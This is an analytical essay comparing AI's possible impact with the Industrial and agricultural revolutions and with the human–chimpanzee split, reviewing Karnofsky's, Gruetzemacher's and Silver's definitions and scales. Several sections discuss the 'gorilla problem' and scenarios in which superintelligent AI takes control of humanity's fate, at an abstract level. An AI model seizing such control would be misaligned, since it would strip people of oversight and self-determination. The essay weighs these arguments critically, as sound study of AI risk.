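A linear chart can also make steady growth look like a sudden break. Something that doubles every century for three thousand years grows at a constant rate, but five centuries before the end it has reached only 3% of its final height, so the line looks flat and then shoots up. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, accepted the size of the modern gains in Muehlhauser's chart but questioned the sharpness of the turn. A logarithmic chart can settle this, because steady growth appears as a straight line that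 bends only when the growth rate changes. Muehlhauser reported that the jump between 1800 and 1870 was still there after a reader redrew his chart this way. The jump is therefore a real change in growth, at least if the flat part before it is right.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* plots the same history as the doubling time of the economy, which makes the sharp corner disappear. Doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that would reach zero, meaning infinitely fast growth, around the early twenty-first century. Garfinkel's doubts apply most strongly to this chart, because much of the line consists of ancient estimates. The Industrial Revolution no longer appears as a break with the past, and the recent period is the unusual one. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term trend.

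## How have comparisons with the past been turned into definitions and rating scales?

The claim that AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution leaves unclear which of the revolution's effects AI is supposed to match. Two writers tried to make such comparisons more exact. Holden Karnofsky used one as a definition in 2016, when he ran Open Philanthropy. Nate Silver, a statistician best known for forecasting elections, arranged a series of them into a ten-level scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024).

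### Karnofsky's two definitions

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that when deciding which causes to fund, he likes to ask what the highest imaginable impact of each would be, even if it is unlikely. The US policy changes he had looked at might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year at most. For larger impacts, he suggested listing the most significant developments in history and asking whether a cause could produce a comparable one. He expected that almost none could, but he saw a serious possibility that AI could lead to a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

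His first definition describes transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...". This compares only the size of the transitions, and leaves open how AI would cause one and whether people would welcome it.

Karnofsky thought this wording left a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

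- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of farming or industry.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half its wages. They would have to do them unaided and for about what it costs to employ people.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

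The items on science and on surveillance both repeat the comparison that the list was supposed to clarify. Only the item on jobs can be checked without deciding what counts as comparable to farming. It needs a fixed year because people tend to move to other work when machines take over their tasks, so a test based on current jobs would keep getting harder to meet. It also needs the word "unaided". Most of the world's workers farmed in 1800, and machines now do most of that work in rich countries, so without this word the tractor and the combine harvester might have passed a similar test.

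Karnofsky conceded that the detailed definition is "far from precise" and that neither definition strictly implies the other. He meant the detailed one partly to help people imagine judging one day whether transformative AI has arrived.

### Why define AI by its effects?

Most terms for advanced AI describe what a machine can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, contrasts these terms with Karnofsky's, which refers to effects on human well-being.

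Karnofsky had several reasons for preferring a definition based on effects. It let him set aside debates that made no difference to a funder, such as whether a machine would be conscious. He also wanted to include AI that is much better than people in only a few fields. A system that read the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking many ordinary human abilities, and its risks could differ from those of a superintelligence. Finally, his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years relied on there being many routes to it, some of which don't require copying most of what a brain does.

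The cost is that researchers can test an ability as soon as a machine has it, whereas effects take time and depend on laws, prices and habits as well as on the machine. Writers also slide from one kind of definition to the other. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as software that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, then gives Karnofsky's comparison as if it were another way of putting the same thing. But an AI that transformed the world through materials science alone would meet Karnofsky's definition and fail the other. A machine that outdid people at everything, but that every government banned, would have the ability without the effects. (It would also pass Karnofsky's own test about jobs, which asks only what AI systems are capable of. This is one way in which his two definitions come apart.)

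The definition also doesn't fix when the transition has to happen. Open Philanthropy later explained that it did not necessarily expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within a few decades, but saw a decent chance that AI developments in that time would "lock in" such effects, as early industry may have done by 1810. This makes sense for a funder, which has to act before the outcome is settled, but it means the world could cross the threshold without anyone being able to tell. In 1810, for example, British output per person was less than a third above its level in 1760, according to estimates now widely used.

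### Three sizes of transformation

Open Philanthropy found that most people unfamiliar with its work misunderstood the definition. They had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller.

Other writers had defined the term differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and found all of them ambiguous. One requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what counts as radical. Another covers everything between a narrow task, such as playing a video game, and superintelligence. The White House had announced in 2018 that AI was already transforming American life, presumably without meaning a change on the scale of the agricultural revolution. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a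 European think tank, lists definitions ranging from a modest reorganisation of industries up to Karnofsky's, and settles on "radical changes" because the literature is still so unclear.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed separating the meanings along three dimensions. Every transformative change, in their view, is practically irreversible: no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Abolishing electricity now would probably kill very large numbers of people, for example. Changes then differ in breadth, meaning how many aspects of life they reach, and in extremity, meaning how large they are for their time. From these dimensions they built three levels:

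- *Narrowly transformative AI* irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They thought that the AI of their day could already do this if governments used it widely enough for surveillance or drone swarms.
- *Transformative AI* changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of it would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy.
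- *Radically transformative AI* is also extreme enough to change the measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse a trend that had seemed irreversible. This is the level of farming and industry.

The distinction between electricity and the Industrial Revolution is useful, but writers still blur it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) introduces AI as a general-purpose technology with parallels to the Industrial Revolution and cites mechanisation and electrification together as precedents, so a reader can't tell which size of change is meant. The new labels also cause confusion. What Karnofsky called "transformative" is now called "radically transformative", while "transformative" now describes change on the scale of electricity, which falls short of his definition. Readers therefore have to check whose definition is being used.

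The levels also combine breadth and extremity into a single scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that the two usually go together and that they kept to such cases for pragmatic reasons. Nuclear weapons are hard to place on this scale because they have affected few domains so far, but a large nuclear war would be about as extreme as anything in history.

Another difficulty is that no single past technology matches the top level. Scholars don't agree that steam, the obvious candidate, or any other invention produced change of that size alone. Changes that large came from clusters of technologies, together with other social changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may itself be a cluster, since the same underlying methods yield language systems, vision systems and robots. If so, comparing AI with a whole transition is more appropriate than it looks.

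In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose a measurable definition. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call AI transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times the historical rate. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and statistical agencies already estimate it.

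Even with a unit, this definition needs a baseline, because the choice of baseline determines whether the classic Industrial Revolution would pass the test. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew about two and a half times as fast from 1810 to 1860 as in the two centuries before 1800, so it would fail against that period. It would pass easily against the centuries before 1600, when productivity hardly grew at all.

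### Silver's ten levels

Karnofsky set a single threshold that AI either meets or doesn't, while Silver proposed a scale with several levels in *On the Edge*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's description of it at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver borrowed two features from the earthquake scale that Charles Richter devised in 1935. Each level is ten times as powerful as the one below it, and higher levels are rarer, with 6s occurring about ten times as often as 7s.

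Technologies begin to affect the wider society at 6 on the Technological Richter Scale. In the bottom half of the scale, a 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, a 2 is a better way to brine chicken that only your family knows about, and a 3 gets as far as a patent or a prototype. A 4 is something that somebody pays for, and a 5 is a leading product in its category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos.

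In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of experts about the scale and gave its levels short names, partly drawn from Silver's descriptions. The table lists these names beside his examples.

| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples | Name used by Murphy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disruption within one field and some ripples beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the microwave oven, the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) | Technology of the year |
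| 7 | A measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) | Technology of the decade |
| 8 | Broad disruption throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet | Technology of the century |
| 9 | An undeniable and permanent change in the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, farming, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Technology of the millennium |
| 10 | A new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | Humans becoming the dominant species | Epoch-defining event |

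Silver called nuclear weapons an odd case. He included them because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity, so his rating of them, unlike his rating of the wheel, is based partly on what they might do.

Silver's past example of a 10 is a change in which species dominates the Earth, and he wrote that AI would qualify by "wresting control of this dominant position from humans", or through some other kind of technological singularity. Other writers use the number more loosely. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes "Richter 10.0 AI" as systems that can do practically anything people can, along with robots of similar ability and much better materials and manufacturing. Humans might remain in charge in that scenario, so two people who both predict a 10 may disagree about whether humanity loses control.

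Silver's past 10, human dominance, is also hard to separate from one of his 9s, the invention of farming. He placed human dominance in the Holocene, roughly the last twelve thousand years, and said that it defines that epoch, though geologists date the Holocene from the warming at the end of the last ice age. Humans altered the Earth in those years largely by farming it, so the 10 includes much of what farming did to the planet.

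### Ten times what?

Silver described earthquake magnitude as a measure of energy and a magnitude 7 earthquake as ten times more powerful than a magnitude 6. Each step on Richter's scale actually means ten times the amplitude of the shaking and about 32 times the energy. The mistake does no harm in seismology, because instruments record the shaking and anyone can convert amplitude into energy. No instrument measures the impact of an invention such as the wheel, so on a scale for technology it matters what is supposed to increase tenfold with each step.

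Silver's ratings could be read as measures of monetary value. Mowshowitz reports an estimate by the chatbot Claude that microwave ovens have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time. Silver rates the microwave a 6 and farming a 9, which would make farming worth about a thousand times as much, or $4,500 trillion, nearly forty years of current world output. That is not an unreasonable figure for farming, but the wheel and the printing press would have to be worth roughly as much, and Silver did not arrive at any of his ratings this way.

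On Silver's scale, farming is one level above the internet, so it should count for about ten times as much. Because Silver uses decimals, the implied ratio could be anything from slightly more than one to nearly a hundred, and other measures produce ratios outside that range. Farming raised the number of people alive perhaps 180-fold by 1800, while the internet has added few if any. Farming did not lastingly raise output per person, so by that measure the ratio would be less than one.

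Assigning credit is even harder. Foragers could not have built the internet, so if an invention gets credit for everything it made possible, farming's score includes the internet, along with electricity and the printing press, and a score of ten internets is far too low. If an invention gets credit only for what would not have happened otherwise, any particular group of farming pioneers gets a small score, because people in several parts of the world took up farming independently.

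The arithmetic does work for the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list eight general-purpose technologies since 1770, from steam power to the internet. If each is worth exactly 8.0, all eight together come to 8.9, close to the 9 that Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution. Treating the broad industrial transition as the sum of its technologies is therefore at least coherent. The match may well be luck, because the list could easily be made longer or shorter.

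High levels are rare on both scales, but for technologies the rarity is partly built into the names of the levels. Seismologists discovered that big earthquakes are rarer by measuring each one and then counting how many there were of each size. Calling something the technology of the century ranks it against other inventions of that century, and the best invention of a century with little innovation may be smaller than the tenth best of a century with a lot. Three technologies of the century, electricity, cars and the internet, all reached the public within little more than a hundred years.

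### How far judges differ

The missing unit matters more because people place the same inventions at different levels. Mowshowitz likes the scale, but he disputes several of Silver's placements. Silver put the blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, in the 7s. Mowshowitz objected that it clearly matters less than the microwave, a 6, and ran a poll comparing it with various 6s. It lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 "at best". Since each level represents a tenfold increase, he and Silver differ by a factor of roughly ten or more over a technology that had existed for fifteen years. He also thought Silver had underrated credit cards, at least if debit cards count, and that credit cards and mobile phones could plausibly be 8s.

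The polls also produced some agreement. Microwaves lost heavily to the real 7s, as Silver's ratings imply. Electricity easily beat cars and the internet. Silver puts all three in the same level, though a level is wide enough to hold large differences. These were informal polls of people who follow Mowshowitz, so their agreement may show only that they think alike.

Readers who commented on *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* questioned other ratings. One pointed out that printing existed in Asia for a thousand years with little cultural effect, so Silver's 9 seems to apply to printing in early modern Europe rather than to the press in general. The same reader expected blockchains to have no impact until most economically important people can use them cheaply, and a great deal after that. Another asked whether any war of the last quarter century would have gone differently if aliens had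 disabled every nuclear weapon in 2000.

Another reader suggested ranking technologies with the Elo system used for chess players, which turns the results of many pairings into a score. This would improve on one author's opinion by using the judgment of many people, but it still would not supply the missing unit. An Elo gap reflects how reliably one side wins, so if every judge thought electricity slightly more important than air conditioning, electricity would win every time and the gap would look enormous.

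### An 8 or a 10

Mowshowitz mainly uses the scale in arguments about AI. In his *Book Review* of *On the Edge*, he called it "very good Rhetorical Innovation", because people can use it to put a number on what they expect. He noticed that most of the serious arguments he heard for not worrying about AI were reasons to think that a 10 would never arrive, rather than that humanity would survive one. He wanted people who hold this view to say that they expect about an 8, and that anything from 9 upwards would be very worrying. The debate could then turn to whether AI will get that far.

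Writing in 2024, when GPT-4 was typical of the best models, he thought AI would eventually be an 8, or "only internet big", even if progress stopped at the next generation, with models at the level of GPT-5. With the improvements he was confident of, he raised the rating to 8.5. He thought any substantial advance beyond that generation would take AI into the 9s and then almost at once to 10, since AI at that level would probably be smarter than people or able to build something that was. He could hardly imagine it stopping at 9, whereas the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) spread their probability over 8, 9 and 10.

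The different ratings in this debate reflect a real disagreement, mostly about what AI will be able to do. Mowshowitz's 10 is shorthand for machines smarter than humans, and someone who answers 8 usually doubts that such machines will come or that they would matter much. Karnofsky defined AI by its effects partly to avoid arguing about whether machines would match human minds, but people rating those effects here are still having that argument.

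People who agree about the technology can still rate it differently, depending on whether they count effects so far or effects to come. Mowshowitz granted that AI had not yet had as much impact as the technologies Silver rated 7, but he gave it an 8 because he considered the remaining impact inevitable. In his Twitter poll on how advanced models would have to become to be at least as big as the internet, only 45% of respondents agreed with him that the next generation would be enough. Murphy and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by asking for AI's net impact by the end of 2040.

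The panel's organizers told panelists that they would never resolve the Technological Richter Scale question, since it is "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for thoughtful reasoning instead of accuracy. Most of their other questions about AI will eventually have a right answer, from employment statistics or test scores, for example, and the panel can vote in 2030 on how fast AI has progressed.

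Technologies are easier to rate once their effects are known, but that may take a very long time. Fire, the wheel and printing look like clear 9s now because people have had centuries or more to see their effects. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when the Industrial Revolution was under way by the usual dating, but he expected growth to stop, so he would probably not have given the steam engine a 9.

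## What does comparing AI with the split between humans and chimpanzees claim?

About 6 to 7 million years ago, a population of African apes split into the lineages that led to humans and chimpanzees. There are now more than eight billion humans. Perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees at most remain in the wild, and the future of their forests depends on what humans decide. When people compare AI with this split, their claim may be about size, meaning that the arrival of superintelligence would matter as much as the arrival of humans did. Or it may be about mechanism, meaning that a modest difference in brains gave one species control over the fate of the other, so a further step in intelligence could do so again.

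The claim about size could be true without the claim about control, and vice versa. Machines might change the Earth as thoroughly as humans have while staying under human control, or they might take control and then change little. Vinge meant size when he wrote of a change comparable to the rise of human life, but most later writers have been more interested in control.

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument about control its best-known name, the "gorilla problem". Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes a passage in which he says that around ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once there are machines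 substantially more intelligent than they are. The gorilla line branched off earlier than the chimpanzee line, but the argument is the same for either ape.

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that people will build machines with superhuman intelligence, so people will have to keep power over things more powerful than themselves. In explaining where human intelligence came from, Bostrom (2014) mentions upright posture and opposable thumbs in *Superintelligence*, but considers "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" crucial. According to the publisher's summary of the book, Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of humanity would come to depend on a superintelligence, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans.

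Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and gorillas, although both are stronger than humans.
2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. Their greater intelligence came from a fairly small change in the brain.
4. Human brains are well short of the limit of what is possible, and machines can go beyond them.
5. Therefore machines with a similar lead over humans could decide what happens to humans.

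The conclusion is about machines' power and doesn't cover how they would use it, so Russell needs a separate argument for expecting harm. He argues that people are very unlikely to specify a machine's objectives completely and correctly.

The claim that the change in the brain was small matters because it implies that people might get little warning. If humans had needed an enormous improvement to dominate other apes, machines might still dominate humans one day, but only after a long period of being obviously ahead. The claim is also debatable, because human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and a tripling seems minor mainly by comparison with how much engineers can expand a computer.

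Bostrom makes an evolutionary argument that humans are far from the limit of intelligence. In *Science AMA series*, he described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He said they filled that niche because they got there first, and he saw no reason to think they are especially well adapted to it.

### The chimpanzee as a counterexample

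Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used the chimpanzee comparison in a more limited way. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He held that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a civilization. He also pointed out that people with very high IQs don't take over the world, and argued that a brain's parts become harder to coordinate as they get smarter.

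Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objected to several of the points in much the same way, arguing that if the point were sound, humans couldn't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment and have brains with parts to coordinate, yet only humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon.

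This is a good use of the comparison, because a single case is enough to refute a claim that no mind can be far more capable than another. The comparison doesn't show that machines will be far more capable than humans, and Yudkowsky says he isn't trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

He also explains why human geniuses are a poor guide to what is possible. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the genes because of the ability. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal within a species, and Einstein must have had much the same mental adaptations as everybody else, working slightly better. Humans and chimpanzees presumably differ by whole adaptations, so the gap between them is better evidence of how far apart two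 minds can be.

### Urban's staircase

Tim Urban, who writes and illustrates the blog Wait But Why, brought the argument to a much wider readership in a two-part post in 2015. He drew intelligence as a staircase, with animals on the lower steps and humans partway up. His main example was a skyscraper. According to extracts in Toph's Notes' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Urban wrote that a chimpanzee can become familiar with humans and with skyscrapers but can never understand that humans built the skyscraper, because anything so huge must be part of nature. (The notebook credits the post to Yudkowsky by mistake, which is understandable given how close their arguments are.)

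Urban then asked readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans. He wrote, in a paragraph reproduced in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), that the gap between it and humans would be as vast as the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that people would never understand what it could do, even if it tried to explain. A machine on the second-highest step would be to humans as humans are to ants.

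Urban told an audience at Wharton that only a small amount of DNA separates humans from chimpanzees, and that a machine able to improve itself might soon be climbing an evolutionary step every hour. Knowledge at Wharton, which reported on the talk, said that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are fans of his blog, *Wait But Why*. Guan (2015) recommended the blog's series as a "perfect primer for the layperson" on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies.

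Urban's staircase is easy to remember, but it has no unit for the height of a step. Russell accepts the argument about control but rejects the idea of a single scale. He points out that a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, and that a chess program has the opposite strengths. He concludes that there will be no single moment when AI passes human intelligence. A machine might be far better than humans at most things and worse at others, which a single step on the staircase can't represent.

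The staircase also puts all humans on the same step. Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow, so AI should pass through it quickly. A Slate Star Codex post compared this argument with evidence collected by Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, and described her evidence as very convincing overall. Grace found that in field after field, computers took decades to get from the level of a mediocre human to that of a genius. Her explanation is that brains with nearly identical designs can still differ a good deal in performance.

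The philosopher Magnus Vinding uses chess as an example in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He notes that computers first beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. An early beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and estimates put the best possible player at around 3600. The gap between beginner and champion is therefore more than three times the gap between champion and perfect play, the opposite of what the staircase suggests.

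The estimate of 3600 may be too low, since the strongest programs already have ratings about that high on separate lists for programs. But even on Vinding's figures, the champion would score less than 2% against the perfect player. Chess is therefore evidence that the range of human ability is not narrow, and that a player only fairly slightly better than the best human would win almost every time.

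Yudkowsky's favourite example is Go, where a program called AlphaGo Zero went from nothing to far above every human in three days by playing against itself. This is consistent with Grace's decades, because people took decades to learn how to build a program that could do this in three days of training.

### Powerful brains without much power

For most of their existence, humans had human brains but little of their present power. New Statesman points out that people had the same bodies and brains fifty thousand years ago as today, but have only recently shown how special they are. David Chapman goes further in his book *Better without AI*, which a commenter on the essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that made a significant difference began to accumulate only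 a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture evolved rather than because people became cleverer.

Chapman overstates his case. Long before farming, hunter-gatherers had reached Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees have never spread beyond tropical Africa. These hunter-gatherers probably also helped to wipe out many of the large animals they found there. Still, most of the growth in human power came without a matching growth in brains.

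*The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, makes the fullest case for culture. As another commenter on the essay summarizes the book, people are not very good at surviving on intelligence alone. European explorers died in places where hunter-gatherers lived well, unless local people taught them how to survive. Some groups that became isolated and too small lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Chimpanzees beat humans at some mental tasks, including some tests of working memory and games that reward being unpredictable. Humans are uniquely good at copying one another, so each generation starts with what the last one knew. Most people can learn arithmetic, for example, though few would have invented Arabic numerals.

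If Henrich is right, the gorilla problem starts from a mistaken premise, because humans rule over gorillas mainly through accumulated knowledge, much more than through individual intelligence. A machine that reasoned better than anyone but began with no knowledge might be as helpless as an explorer in the Arctic.

Bostrom's account of human origins already contains his reply, since it lists the ability to accumulate information over generations as one result of the changes in the brain. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human culture, and none came close to a child's command of language. Human brains therefore seem necessary for human power, though they aren't sufficient. Urban gave culture much more credit in later writing, where he says language gives a group of people a collective intelligence far greater than any individual's.

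Second Thoughts compares humans to a virus to explain how a small change in brains could have had an enormous effect. An outbreak dies away if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, but spreads through the population if each infects 1.1. After fifty rounds of infection, an outbreak of 1,000 cases would produce about 5 new cases per round at the lower rate and about 117,000 at the higher one. Knowledge may work similarly. A group keeps advancing if it discovers even slightly more than it forgets, and otherwise stays where it is.

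Yudkowsky has another argument for the importance of brains, which he mentions in his reply to Chollet and sets out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identifies the key issue there as the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging them once the benefit of extra tissue no longer outweighs the energy it uses. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years, so he infers that the returns to brain size were increasing. But Henrich's account predicts the same growth. Cooking and other food processing allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, bigger brains could hold more culture, and more culture made bigger brains more useful. Brain growth is therefore poor evidence for either side.

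### Can the leap happen twice?

If a small change mattered so much because it took humans over a threshold, the original leap is easier to understand but harder to repeat. Vinding calls this leap a "zero-to-one difference". The step from no symbolic language to having one can happen only once, as can the step from tools that never improve to technology that builds on itself. Scientists have already worked out the basics of how life evolved, and further discoveries in biology will matter less than the move from no understanding to what is known now. A superintelligence could harvest far more energy than humans do, but Vinding regards this as a difference of degree because humans also harvest more than they used to.

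Vinding makes the same point about understanding. He quotes Robin Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson said that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a civilization that has turned its whole solar system into a computer. Naam can use physics to calculate the limits on its computing, and game theory and evolutionary theory to predict that different patterns of information within it would compete for resources.

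This is convincing against Urban's claim that people could never understand what a higher machine does. One of Yudkowsky's examples even supports the critics. He notes that someone in 1517 shown the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature depends on pressure. But a bright person from 1517 could have learned the physics within months, which no chimpanzee could do.

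However, people can lose control of something they understand. A strong chess player can work out after the game why a program's move was good, but that doesn't help during the game. Naam can say how much computing his solar system would do but not what the computing would be used for. Differences of degree have also often decided which humans ruled others. Both sides in Europe's colonial wars had language and accumulated technology, and a modest lead in ships and guns was often enough to win. So Vinding gives good reasons to doubt that people will be as baffled as chimpanzees, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they could be as powerless.

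*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* examines powerlessness more directly, by asking what happens when other species of unequal intelligence live side by side. Lions and leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, which are cleverer than they are. The essay finds no general pattern of the smartest animal in an area controlling the others. Humans and chimpanzees are only one example, and the human advantage looks more like a difference in kind than in degree. A similar difference might separate humans from AI, but the author calls this an open question and has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

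The most popular candidate for such a divide is AI's ability to copy what it has learned. Yudkowsky points out in his reply for MIRI that every newborn human has to start from scratch because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. A commenter on the essay adds that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes and be an expert in every field at once. Another imagines copies that share the same goals and update each other's memories. If culture made humans powerful, machines with a much better version of it might become even more powerful, and Henrich's account would then be a reason to worry.

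The essay's author wasn't sure, but suspected that passing on knowledge at all may matter much more than passing it on faster. Another commenter pointed out that language models rely heavily on the culture that people have put on the internet. Someone with the same program and enough computing power in 1950 might have achieved little. AlphaGo Zero partly answers this point because it learned without any human games, but the rules of Go make it possible to determine exactly who won each game with almost no computation. Mathematics is similar when a computer can check the proof, while a new drug still has to go through slow trials in people.

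Yudkowsky also doubts that human minds combine very well. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a single game against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky attributes the result to speech being a slow and narrow connection between brains. He may be right, but Kasparov had grown up studying other people's games, so his victory also depended on culture.

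### Evolution and training

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that AI doesn't develop the way humans evolved. Evolution changes the genes that build a brain, and the brain then learns a great deal within one lifetime, far faster than evolution does. For a very long time, though, nearly everything human ancestors learned was lost when they died. Once culture preserved more of it, human abilities rose quickly with little further change in the brain.

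AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Training changes the network directly, and those changes stay in it. Companies also already train their systems on a large share of what humanity has written. Pope therefore argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a similar sudden leap from AI. He accepted that progress could become very fast for other reasons, for instance if AI contributed to AI research.

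Pope's argument is a problem for people who think that copying is the next threshold. Software has always been easy to copy, so if copying were enough to produce a leap, the leap should have happened already. They can reply that copying helps only when the thing copied is good enough, since a thousand copies of a poor scientist won't discover much. That reply is plausible, but it makes the quality of the individual mind decisive again, and Henrich argued that it wasn't decisive for humans.

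Another reply to Pope is that humans seem to have leapt ahead at least twice. They became far more capable than other human species when they began to make art, symbols and more complex tools, and farming societies later became far more capable than other societies. An end to the waste of learning might explain the first leap, but it's unclear why another followed. The leap to farming took thousands of years, though, so it's a weak precedent for sudden change.

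Apes did not design humans, so they couldn't test their successors in advance or decide against having any. People can do both with AI, and according to the publisher's summary of Bostrom's book, humanity's one advantage is that it makes the first move. This large difference makes the fate of the gorillas a poor forecast, but it doesn't refute the gorilla problem, because Russell presents it as a problem to be solved.

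### If the mechanism fails

If the objections are right, a modest lead in intelligence gives one kind of mind no power over another. Superintelligence could still matter as much as the arrival of humans, but people who say so would then need other support. Vinge's claim would be especially hard to defend, because he inferred the size of the change from a mechanism, the speed at which minds solve problems.

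Campanella (2024) suggests a different basis for the comparison. On this view, an AI that used human language and symbols to build its own culture would be a second highly intelligent species, and meeting it would resemble the arrival of extraterrestrials. Campanella says this would be the first such meeting, but that overlooks the Neanderthals. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, and they disappeared some 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread into Europe. The arrival of a second intelligent species would be the same kind of change as the arrival of the first, but whether it would be as large depends on what the new species did.

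Russell estimates AI's potential economic effect without comparing humans with apes. Raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that is respectable in a rich country, which he takes to be the 88th percentile in the United States, would increase world output almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He assumes only that general-purpose AI could use existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. He also notes that output per person last rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010. His calculation therefore supports comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, which is a much smaller claim than comparing it with the origin of humans.

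Defending the larger claim requires showing that AI will change things that industry did not. The obvious candidate is which minds are in charge of the planet, and Silver reserves the top level of his scale mainly for such a change, but the argument that AI will bring it about has failed here. AI might instead allow people to settle other planets, or create vast numbers of conscious machines. Either could be as large a change as the arrival of humans, but each would need its own argument.

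## How do writers convey the speed of a change as well as its size?

Humans took several million years to evolve, farming took thousands of years to spread, and industry took generations to transform even Britain. Someone who hears that AI will be as big a change as one of these may well picture a slow one, though the speaker usually expects it to be fast. In Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, Max Roser, the economist who founded the site, writes that people find the prospect hard to take seriously partly because the world's past transformations took generations.

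One way to convey speed is to include a growth rate in the definition of transformative AI. Roser cites Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, who defines it as software that raises the growth of world output to 20–30% a year. Output would then double every 2.6 to 3.8 years. Although such a rate is easy to check, it is hard to picture, and writers for a general audience have mostly used stories and timelines instead.

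### The time traveller who dies of shock

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) begins with a man from 1750 whom a time machine brings to 2015. The man sees cars on a highway, hears a concert played fifty years earlier and watches people chat face to face across a continent. Urban thinks he might actually die of shock.

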